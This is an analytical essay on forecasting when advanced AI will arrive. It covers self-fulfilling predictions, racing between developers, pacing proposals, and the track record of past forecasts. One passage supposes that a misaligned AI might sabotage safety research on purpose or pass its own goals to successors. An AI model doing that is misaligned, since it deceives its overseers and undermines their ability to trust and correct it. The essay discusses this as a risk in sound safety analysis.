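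A forecast can be accurate even if it affects what it predicts. In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon showed that an election forecaster could publish an accurate prediction by allowing for voters' reactions to it. The same is possible for AI arrival dates. As a hypothetical example, suppose earlier forecasts attract more money, so AI takes five years plus half the forecast wait. A forecast of six years then leads to arrival in eight, and a forecast of 14 leads to arrival in 12. Only a forecast of ten years comes true. AI forecasters can't work out the equivalent number in practice because nobody knows how strongly people would react.

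### Moore's law as a target

Moore's law is the standard example of a self-fulfilling technology forecast. *Moore's Law at 40* (Moore, 2006) describes how it began. In 1965 Moore plotted the number of components on a chip, found that it had doubled every year since 1959, and extended the line for ten years, from about 60 components to 60,000. The industry stayed close to the line. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years.

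At first, chip companies paid no explicit attention to the pace of improvement. Later they noticed that a new generation of manufacturing technology, with twice the density of components, appeared about every three years. They deliberately kept to that schedule, and their trade association published it in a roadmap. A company that fell behind had higher costs and slower chips, so once everybody knew the schedule, companies tried to beat it. The gap between generations shrank to two years, which raised the growth in density from 26% a year to 41%. At the faster rate, density increases 64-fold over twelve years instead of 16-fold.

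Moore gives this as a strong example of how awareness of a trend can drive an industry. The change of pace supports his view, though competition might have shortened the gap anyway. The Computer History Museum's *1965* also calls his prediction self-fulfilling, but that cannot explain the first decade, when the prediction came true before the industry had adopted it as a goal. Mollick (2006) argues that Moore's law looks accurate partly because people kept revising it. The doubling time changed from one year to two (18 months in many popular versions), and by the early 1980s people were applying the law mainly to memory chips.

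To come true, a forecast also needs engineers who can meet it and customers who will pay. Moore once extrapolated the growth of wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, to a diameter of 57 inches by 2000. The large wafers he described in 2006 were about 12 inches across.

### Short timelines and rivalry

AI companies compete with one another and have no shared roadmap to superintelligence. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, which argued that AGI could arrive by 2027 and that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. He was also raising money for an investment fund based on this thesis. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) replied that leaders who believed this argument could justify almost anything to win, including nationalising laboratories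 and excluding foreign researchers. Some of Kannegieter's technical doubts now look mistaken, such as the claim that language models cannot reason. But the worry about rivalry doesn't depend on them, because a belief in short timelines can start a race whether or not it is true.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. This is too strong if it means that belief is enough, since Japan's Fifth Generation project fell short of its goals despite its backers' belief in it. The argument is more plausible as an explanation of why competitors who know the risks keep going.

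*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes how promoters can predict a date for AGI that is near enough to justify rapid investment and light regulation, but far enough away that nobody can hold them to account for failing to deliver it.

As with hiring, a single burst of investment would save little time. If training compute is growing 4.5-fold a year, a forecast that doubled spending overnight would give developers the same compute five and a half months sooner. A forecast that stopped investors from losing interest could save far more time.

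Warnings can have the same effect as promises, because a technology that could threaten humanity also sounds powerful. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they feared what would happen if Google alone controlled advanced AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly to put more emphasis on safety. Both companies now compete to build the most capable models.

### Restraint by December 2026

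Warnings had led to very little binding restraint by December 2026. Anthropic dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause that February. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organisers of the Center for AI Safety's November statement cited this decision against the company.

A company can reasonably argue against pausing alone. If its closest rival is three months behind, even a long pause delays the most capable AI by only about three months, and the rival then leads. But a public commitment to pause gives other companies something to match, and a company that withdraws its own promise will find it harder to ask others to stop.

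Companies and their staff have increasingly asked governments to decide the pace of AI. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes, not any single laboratory, should set it. In the July statement, which had over 1,300 signatories by IFP's count, employees of AI companies asked the US government only to help develop ways of pacing AI research, not to start using them.

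Congress had three major AI proposals before it on 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress had passed the draft that day, those measures would have started in mid-2028, after the year in which the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher.

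Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Donald Trump, after meeting Xi Jinping in November, said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

### How much time could pacing buy?

In August, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes four options for the US government and calls them all tentative.

The simplest option is a temporary pause. The government could require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would leave none for training. A looser rule would reserve at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish their safety work, so a company that secretly used the 25% to improve its models would have to share the results with its competitors.

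A different rule would let companies use AI in their own research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would have little effect while progress was slow but a large one if AI began to improve itself rapidly, so people who doubt that will happen have less reason to object. The most ambitious option would limit the danger directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that risk below a threshold such as 1% a month. The forecasters acknowledge that 1% a month is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules require the chance of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour.

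They estimate that China's models are four to eight months behind and that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it learns a lot from their models and methods. The United States could therefore gain about a year by acting alone, or more if China chose to slow down too. An international agreement might gain years or even decades.

The delay could be much shorter than the pause. Suppose half of all progress comes from training compute and half from better algorithms, and an agreement stops both for five years while manufacturers keep making chips at the usual rate. When the agreement ends, developers can use all the new chips at once and recover half the lost progress, so the five-year pause delays superintelligence by about two and a half years. An agreement that also limited chip production would prevent this catch-up.

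Ord discussed such agreements with the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2026. He prefers a moratorium to a pause, because a pause implies that work will restart automatically, whereas under a moratorium somebody has to make the case for restarting. He accepts that developers might advance to just below the permitted limit and be ready to race when it lifts. But he thinks a long moratorium could come to seem normal and discourage investors from buying chips they might never be allowed to use.

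The main obstacle to an agreement on AI is checking that the other side complies. Ord thinks many people dismiss this as impossible after less than a day's thought. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted proof that the other was destroying its bombers. Somebody suggested sawing them in half and leaving the pieces on the runway for the other side to see. Countries might similarly destroy matching numbers of chips. But chips are easier to hide than bombers, and an agreement would also have to deal with algorithms, which countries can't physically destroy.

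### Turning a conditional forecast into an unconditional one

Because restraint is possible, many forecasts exclude it, including those Lifland and colleagues made in November. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) had also assumed no large-scale catastrophe, such as a pandemic or nuclear war, and no significant supply chain disruption. If three independent conditions each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is only 73%.

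To get an unconditional forecast, we have to include the futures in which a condition fails. For a slowdown, the calculation is:

chance of arrival = (chance of no slowdown × chance of arrival without one) + (chance of a slowdown × chance of arrival despite it)

Suppose the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 is 50% if there is no slowdown, which is the middle of Lifland and colleagues' range. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance of a slowdown, and that even with one, there is a 10% chance that this AI arrives before 2028, perhaps in a secret project. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%.

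The median can move much more. For example, a forecast might give a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2027, 80% by the end of 2030 and 85% by the end of 2032 if there is no slowdown. Adding a 40% chance of a slowdown that delays arrival by ten years lowers those figures to 30%, 48% and 51%. The median moves from 2027 to 2032, even though the forecaster thinks a slowdown is less likely than not.

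Governments are more likely to act when progress frightens them, but this arithmetic treats a slowdown as equally likely whether progress is fast or slow. Suppose AI is equally likely to be on a fast path, with a 90% chance of arriving before 2028, or a slow path, with a 10% chance. If nobody intervenes, the overall chance is 50%. Now suppose governments stop AI on half of the fast paths and none of the slow ones. The total chance of a slowdown is then 25%, and multiplying 50% by the 75% chance of no slowdown gives 37.5%. The correct answer is 27.5%, because the slowdowns happen only in the futures where AI was most likely to arrive early.

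Conditional forecasts are still useful. Sarma and colleagues point out that a minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. To judge the policy, the minister needs one forecast with it and another without it. An investor or a student choosing a career usually needs the unconditional forecast.

### Recognition before arrival

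Some people think the date when humanity recognises the danger matters more than the date when the technology arrives. The computer scientist Stuart Russell begins *Human Compatible* (2019) with an imaginary email in which a superior alien civilisation warns that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. Humanity replies with an automatic out-of-office message. Russell thought a real email would cause pandemonium, but the expected arrival of superintelligent AI had produced a much weaker response.

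In Russell's story, a civilisation that reads the message in 2020 and meets the aliens in 2050 has thirty years to prepare. One that leaves the message unread until 2055 and meets the aliens in 2060 has only five, although its aliens come later. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because the aliens will come whatever we do. People are building AI, so recognising the danger can delay its arrival as well as give them time to prepare. But there is also no message giving a date for AI's arrival, which makes it easier to keep putting off preparation.

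Ord analysed the choice between early and late work in a 2014 essay, *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk*. The main advantage of waiting is that people can see a problem more clearly when it is close. Early work can set the direction of a field before changing course becomes difficult, and it can train and recruit people who will do more work later.

We can illustrate the effect of growth with invented numbers. Suppose making AI safe takes 10,000 researcher-years, and the number of safety researchers starts at N and grows by 30% a year. The work completed after t years is:

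researcher-years = N × (1.3^t − 1) / ln 1.3

| Researchers at the start | Annual growth | Years to complete the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 4.9 |
| 500 | 30% | 7.0 |
| 500 | 60% | 5.0 |
| 100 | 30% | 12.6 |

If dangerous AI arrives after six years, the field that began with 1,000 people has been ready for about a year, while the field that began with 500 has done only 73% of the work. The smaller field could have caught up by starting a year earlier, or if AI had arrived a year later. Both changes have the same effect in this model because only the time between recognition and arrival matters, so the example doesn't show that earlier recognition matters more than later arrival.

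The better argument for recognising the danger early is that it costs less than delaying AI. If a safety researcher costs $300,000 a year, hiring another 500 at the start would cost $150 million a year. Delaying AI by a year would mean holding back an industry that spends more than $100 billion a year on data centres. Hiring researchers also requires no agreement with China. However, recognising the danger helps only once people act on it, and by 2026 a great many people had recognised it without changing what they did.

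The real safety field was close to the size in the example. The researcher Stephen McAleese estimated that the number of people working full-time on AI safety, including policy, grew from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, or about 40% a year. Over the same period, leading AI companies were increasing their staff two- to threefold a year, so preparation was growing but falling behind. Nobody knows whether safety needs 10,000 researcher-years or a hundred times as many. Some of the work may also have to happen in sequence, in which case adding people would not make up for having fewer years.

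### Can people prepare for something they have not seen?

Early work may solve the wrong problem. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil superintelligent machines to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that people are already planning the trip and should work out what they will breathe when they get there.

Early safety research has a mixed record. Some of the work done before 2017 concerned idealised agents that pursue an explicitly written goal, which is not how today's language models work. Researchers also had no way to plan for models that reason in words people can read. Ord calls this readable reasoning an extraordinary and unexpected advantage, because people can check it for bad intentions.

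Other early work turned out to be very relevant. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. Developers later used this method to make language models more helpful and less offensive. It was an important part of ChatGPT and helped make it a commercial success, which attracted money to AI. The researchers had prepared for the right kind of system, but they probably also made its successors arrive sooner.

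To include this objection in the invented example, suppose that work done in the first three years is worth only a quarter as much as later work, because much of it addresses the wrong problems. The field with 1,000 people then takes 5.8 years instead of 4.9, and the field with 500 takes 7.5 instead of 7.0. Starting with twice as many people still saves 1.7 years, down from 2.1. Most of the benefit remains because the early researchers are still working in the field later, along with the people they have recruited. The benefit would be smaller if early recruits became so attached to obsolete ideas that they held newcomers back.

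### Leaving the work to AI

AI might also do most of the safety research shortly before it becomes dangerous. Suppose AI gives the field that starts with 500 people no help for five years, then makes each researcher ten times as productive. The field completes just over half of the work in those five years and the rest in the next three months. It finishes after 5.3 years, only a few months later than the field that started with twice as many people.

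But the same AI would speed up the research that makes AI more capable. In Cotra's estimate, AI that multiplies researchers' labour by about ten doubles the overall pace of AI progress. If safety research became ten times as fast, researchers would do five times as much safety work for each step in capability. If they also needed experimental compute and got no more of it, the same increase in labour might make their work only about 3.2 times as fast, and they would do 1.6 times as much for each step. The advantage of waiting for AI therefore depends heavily on whether companies give safety researchers enough chips, which is one reason to reserve compute for them by law.

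AI can already do some of this research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents try to reduce ten measurable failures in small models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

AI is much worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models choose between pairs of safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. These results suggest that AI can help a great deal once people have defined a failure and a way to measure it, but that people still have to do much of the defining.

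People may also be unable to trust the results. A misaligned AI, one with goals its developers didn't intend, might do poor safety work on purpose or pass its own goals on to its successor. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, people have to solve at least part of the alignment problem before they can safely hand the rest to AI. Early attention would then be most valuable if it went into making the first automated researchers trustworthy and finding ways to check their work.

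### Hedging across dates

Ord's median of 2038 is for transformative AI under a demanding definition, which requires that it be capable of taking over the world and have at least doubled the pace of science. He thinks of its arrival as the deadline for making AI safe. He cannot rule out that it will arrive within nine months, so he advises governments to prepare for an early date while also building institutions and treaties that may take many years.

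Which projects are worth starting depends on when transformative AI will arrive. If it is two years away, Ord sees no point in starting a European alternative to American AI, but if it is ten years away, that might be the most important project of all. He wants different people to specialise in different dates, because a person who tries to cover every possibility will probably do none of it well. Specialising is dangerous if everybody bets on the same date.

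A calculation supports this division of labour. Suppose safety research starts with 1,000 people and grows by 30% a year, and each 1% increase in the total work completed is equally valuable. If AI arrives in three years, the field will have done about 4,600 researcher-years of work by then, compared with about 85,000 if it arrives in twelve. An extra year of research today is therefore about 19 times as valuable if AI arrives early, because others will have done much less work by then. But recruiting one extra person today, who attracts others at the usual rate, adds 0.1% to the total whichever date is right. Direct research should therefore focus more on the early dates, while recruitment is worthwhile for both.

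Preparing too early can also do harm. Sarma and colleagues note that badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones, and that nobody can count the inventions people abandon because of them. The argument that it is better to be safe than sorry can be used to justify almost any amount of spending if the imagined disaster is bad enough. They recommend starting with measures that would be useful at any date, such as building government expertise in testing AI. Security measures should be planned for an early date. Help for workers can wait for evidence from the labour market, but governments need years to set up the programmes to provide that help.

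They also recommend agreeing in advance on what evidence would make planners reconsider a late date, such as an AI that can complete software projects of several weeks by itself. At the recent pace, the time horizon on METR's tasks would grow from one working week to two in less than four months.

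## How accurate have the forecasts been?

Nobody can say yet whose forecasts of superintelligence are right, because it has not arrived, and its arrival will test each forecast only once. If it arrives in 2027, a person who gave that year a 40% chance will look better than one who gave it 10%, but a single result with a fourfold difference in probability is weak evidence that the first person is the better forecaster. Weather forecasters, by contrast, can check their forecasts against thousands of days. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting.

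Some forecasts can still be scored. Many old predictions have passed their dates, and forecasters have made numerical predictions about smaller milestones, such as test scores, whose outcomes are now known. People who publish a new date every few months also leave a record of how well each date held up against later evidence.

### Always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, the earliest from the 1950s. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Predictions often differed by fifty years, and 15 had already failed.

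The researchers had expected the forecasts to be inaccurate. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat similar tasks and soon find out whether they were right. People forecasting human-level AI are predicting a machine that has never existed, and they may not find out whether they were right during their careers.

The predictions did not fit the popular theory that people predict AI for the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The predictions fit better with the theory that forecasters always put AI 15 to 25 years away, which is close enough to make the work seem important but too far off to embarrass them. Of the 95 predictions, 34 fell between 16 and 25 years ahead, and the failed predictions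 showed much the same pattern.

The study's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts gave nearly identical predictions, rested on a misread spreadsheet, according to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*. The column thought to identify experts recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model. Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them. The share that fell 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% for researchers working on general AI, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Predictions do cluster in that range, but least among people outside the field, and the study no longer shows that experts have no special insight.

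A cluster also doesn't show that its dates are wrong. A forecast of "16 to 25 years" made in 1965 was mistaken, but the same forecast made in 2012 gives 2028–2037, which looks quite reasonable now.

Some current forecasts fit the "twenty years away" pattern better than others. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave medians of 2047 and 2050 this spring, 21 and 24 years ahead. In the large surveys of AI researchers, the median for HLMI fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, a decline that a habit of answering "twenty years" would not have produced.

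### How common was early optimism?

Muehlhauser (2016), then at Open Philanthropy, concluded that enthusiasm about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers have exaggerated how strong it was even then. He had read several histories of the field and traced many famous predictions to their original sources. Sceptics, by contrast, often say that AI researchers have promised human-level machines since the 1950s and never delivered.

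Some early forecasts were too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he expected an explosion of machine intelligence in 1978, and by 1970 he expected a machine far beyond human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years. These dates were 20, 16 and 24 years ahead, all inside Armstrong and Sotala's window, even though the predicted date moved from 1979 to 1994.

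Other famous quotations are less reliable. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky vehemently denied saying this, and his denial is easy to believe because the article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He later said he had agreed with John McCarthy, who thought such a machine was between four and four hundred years away.

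The best evidence of what ordinary researchers thought is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. Asked when computers would show adult human intelligence, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years. Nearly three quarters therefore correctly expected it to take until after 1992.

Muehlhauser notes that most early papers gave no date at all, and that sceptics may have had less reason to publish one. If so, collections of published predictions would contain too many optimists. The collection he examined, a later version of Armstrong and Sotala's, also has the problem that about 70% of its 65 forecasts came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

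The boom of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. The collection includes only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. Researchers remembered the earlier disappointment and coined the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel to warn one another about inflated expectations. The common claim that the field promises human-level AI every decade is therefore wrong for at least two decades.

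The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, also did well. In 1965 he argued that the methods of the time would not lead to general intelligence. AI researchers hardly answered him then. Muehlhauser found the argument largely correct and impressive in hindsight, though he can't know whether it would have persuaded him in 1965. He counts Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh among those who thought Dreyfus was right on many points. Their 2014 paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, uses Dreyfus's criticism as one of its five case studies. Dreyfus was judging methods that people could already examine, which is probably easier than predicting when somebody will find better ones.

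### What the tournaments found

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in a tournament with 172 questions about threats to humanity. The answers to 38 are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what later happened in AI.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
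| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The four results are not independent, because the unexpectedly rapid improvement of language models accounts for much of each. If they were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the specialists' probabilities as under the superforecasters'.

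The specialists were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may simply expect their own subject to advance quickly, and this bias would have made their AI forecasts more accurate even if they didn't understand AI better than the superforecasters. Over all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

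Individuals in both groups also did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions favored these rules because they concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not beat trend extrapolation.

People's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views about long-term risks, so we can't use a good three-year record to decide whose forecasts about superintelligence to believe for the next thirty years.

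A later group forecast AI systems' test scores much more accurately. Epoch AI reports the forecasts that 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals with early timelines for advanced AI, made for the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; the human experts' reference score is 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
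| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Their worst errors were about how much attention AI would get from customers and voters. The forecasters predicted its capabilities much more accurately. They underestimated AI companies' revenue by nearly half and overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. Part of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting figure in the survey, but even with the correct figure, the more optimistic forecasters, who assumed revenue would triple, would have predicted only $19 billion.

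The leaders of AI companies have mostly erred the other way. Todd finds that over the 18 months to October 2026 they were slightly too optimistic, and that advances they predicted would take six months typically took six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a worse record for prominent predictions. By August, five of the 12 it tracks had been settled, and one, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The other four had predicted dates that were too early, including Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The two findings are compatible because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true three months late as a miss. It also covers the most prominent forecasts, which are probably bolder than most.

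### From 2027 to the 2030s and back

The AI Futures Project has described in unusual detail how its forecasts have changed. The table gives the years by which two of its members thought top-expert-dominating AI, or something close to it, had a 50% chance of arriving. The figures up to January 2026 come from the project's own history of its forecasts, for which it had to infer some of the oldest figures from other statements.

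| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

A forecaster who uses evidence well should find it hard to predict the direction of their next revision, because any change they expect should already be in their forecast. Lifland moved the forecast date earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, which suggests a slow reaction to the evidence. The revisions were also not based entirely on evidence about AI. In 2021 Lifland gave less weight to early dates because people who expect them are drawn to AI safety, but Lifland now attributes the mid-2024 revision at least partly to spending a lot of time with such people.

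In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI automates its own development during 2027. They considered that year the most likely, but their median estimates were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of the co-authors suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning about four in five possible futures would be slower.

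In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had at first run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. In the scenario, AI scored 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. At 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would begin to take over its own development around the end of 2027, 32 months after the scenario was published instead of 21, and reach superintelligence in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow down.

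By then the AI Futures Project had also rebuilt its forecasting model. The new version, released in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

The dates soon began to move earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's time horizon was growing faster than they had assumed, so they cut their estimate of its doubling time from five and a half months to four or four and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for automating coding, which would have moved his date even if the trend had not changed. He had thought it would take an AI that could do three-year tasks with 80% reliability,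 but after seeing Claude Opus 4.6 he reduced this to one year.

METR's report on Anthropic then implied a speed-up that had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive model of Lifland and colleagues. Within days, everyone in the group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Lifland's median date for top-expert-dominating AI had been 2035 at the start of the year. Ten months later, everyone in the group put the chance of such AI arriving before 2028 at 35% or higher.

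METR's report seemed to contradict the assumption that had pushed the dates back in December, which was that AI would not speed up research much for some time. It is still unclear whether that assumption was wrong. If extra chips for experiments caused much of Anthropic's acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, the December assumption may have been about right and the November forecast may be wrong. How accurate the scenario looks also depends heavily on what it is compared with. Its speed-up from AI was five months behind what METR's report implies for Anthropic. But according to Naam, the tasks that AI in the scenario could complete with 80% success by this autumn were more than 110 times as long as those that OpenAI and Google report from their own use.

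The group's forecast is now back at the year it started with. The group published the reasons for its revisions, which few other forecasters do. But its dates have moved several years in both directions within 19 months, so the current one could move as far again.

### Which methods erred, and which way?

Superintelligent AI has not arrived yet, so we can judge most forecasting methods only by whether later evidence moved their estimated dates earlier or later. This test is provisional because the later evidence could also be misleading.

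| Method | What it gave | Error so far | Did it model growth in money and researchers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneers' judgement, 1957–70 | 1970s to 1990s | Too early | No |
| Moravec's brain comparison, 1988 | About 2010 | Too early | No, only the trend in computing |
| Bio Anchors, 2020 | About 2050 | Probably too late; measured inputs give about 2030 | Money, but not researchers |
| Metaculus, 2020 | About 2070 | Probably too late; about 2033 by early 2026 | No |
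| Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 and 2022 | 2061 and 2060 | Probably too late; 2047 a year later | No |
| Davidson's clocks, 2021 | 8% chance by 2036 | Probably too low | Both, on separate clocks |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Most likely 2027 | Too fast in 2025, unclear since | Both |

Over about six years, the median date that Metaculus users forecast for AGI moved 37 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues, who report these figures, warn that the site's definition of AGI is easier to meet than many others.

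People who made forecasts during the enthusiasm of the 1960s gave dates that were too early, as did those who assumed, like Moravec, that fast enough computers would be sufficient. Goertzel's forecast of ten years, which ran out in 2016, was also too early. Most forecasts made between 2016 and 2022, just before spending rose sharply, now look too late. One explanation for both errors is that forecasters assume the current level of attention will last. In the 1960s they did not expect budgets to shrink, and few 2010s forecasts allowed for companies spending $100 billion a year.

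This explanation fits some of the methods better than others. Cotra modelled spending and got it roughly right, but the Bio Anchors forecast was still too late because algorithms improved much faster than she expected. The model treated algorithmic progress as a fixed trend. Tying that trend to the number of researchers might have accounted for part of the speed-up as many more people entered the field. Davidson included researchers and compute, but assumed far too little spending on training runs. Including attention in a model helps only if the forecaster predicts it well, and the 2025 survey suggests that people find this harder than predicting test scores.

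Extending a measured trend has done best over periods of one to three years, but its forecasts are too late whenever the trend steepens. Todd's March 2025 estimates for the end of 2026 assumed that progress would continue on trend, and they turned out too slow. The method has no record over ten or twenty years because no current trend in AI ability has run that long.

Bostrom's 1998 article contains one of the few old forecasts that could still come true. He argued that superintelligence was likely in the first third of this century, or by 2033. The fastest supercomputers passed his low estimate of the brain's speed in 2005 and his high one by 2018. Both dates were within the years he gave, but neither advance produced human-level AI.

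Armstrong and Sotala put Bostrom's argument in a class they called "Moore's law hence AI". They objected that such arguments work only if AI needs no new insights, and that their proponents seldom show this. Developers did need at least one new insight, the transformer. Bostrom expected fast hardware to lead soon to the right software. That now looks more reasonable than it did in 2012, because developers found much of what was missing by running large experiments on fast chips.

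With seven years left in Bostrom's range, forecasters disagree about whether he will be right. The AI Futures Project's dates fall well within that range, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel doesn't expect even AGI until about fifteen years after it ends. The 2022 tournament included a question that will be settled sooner, on whether Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.
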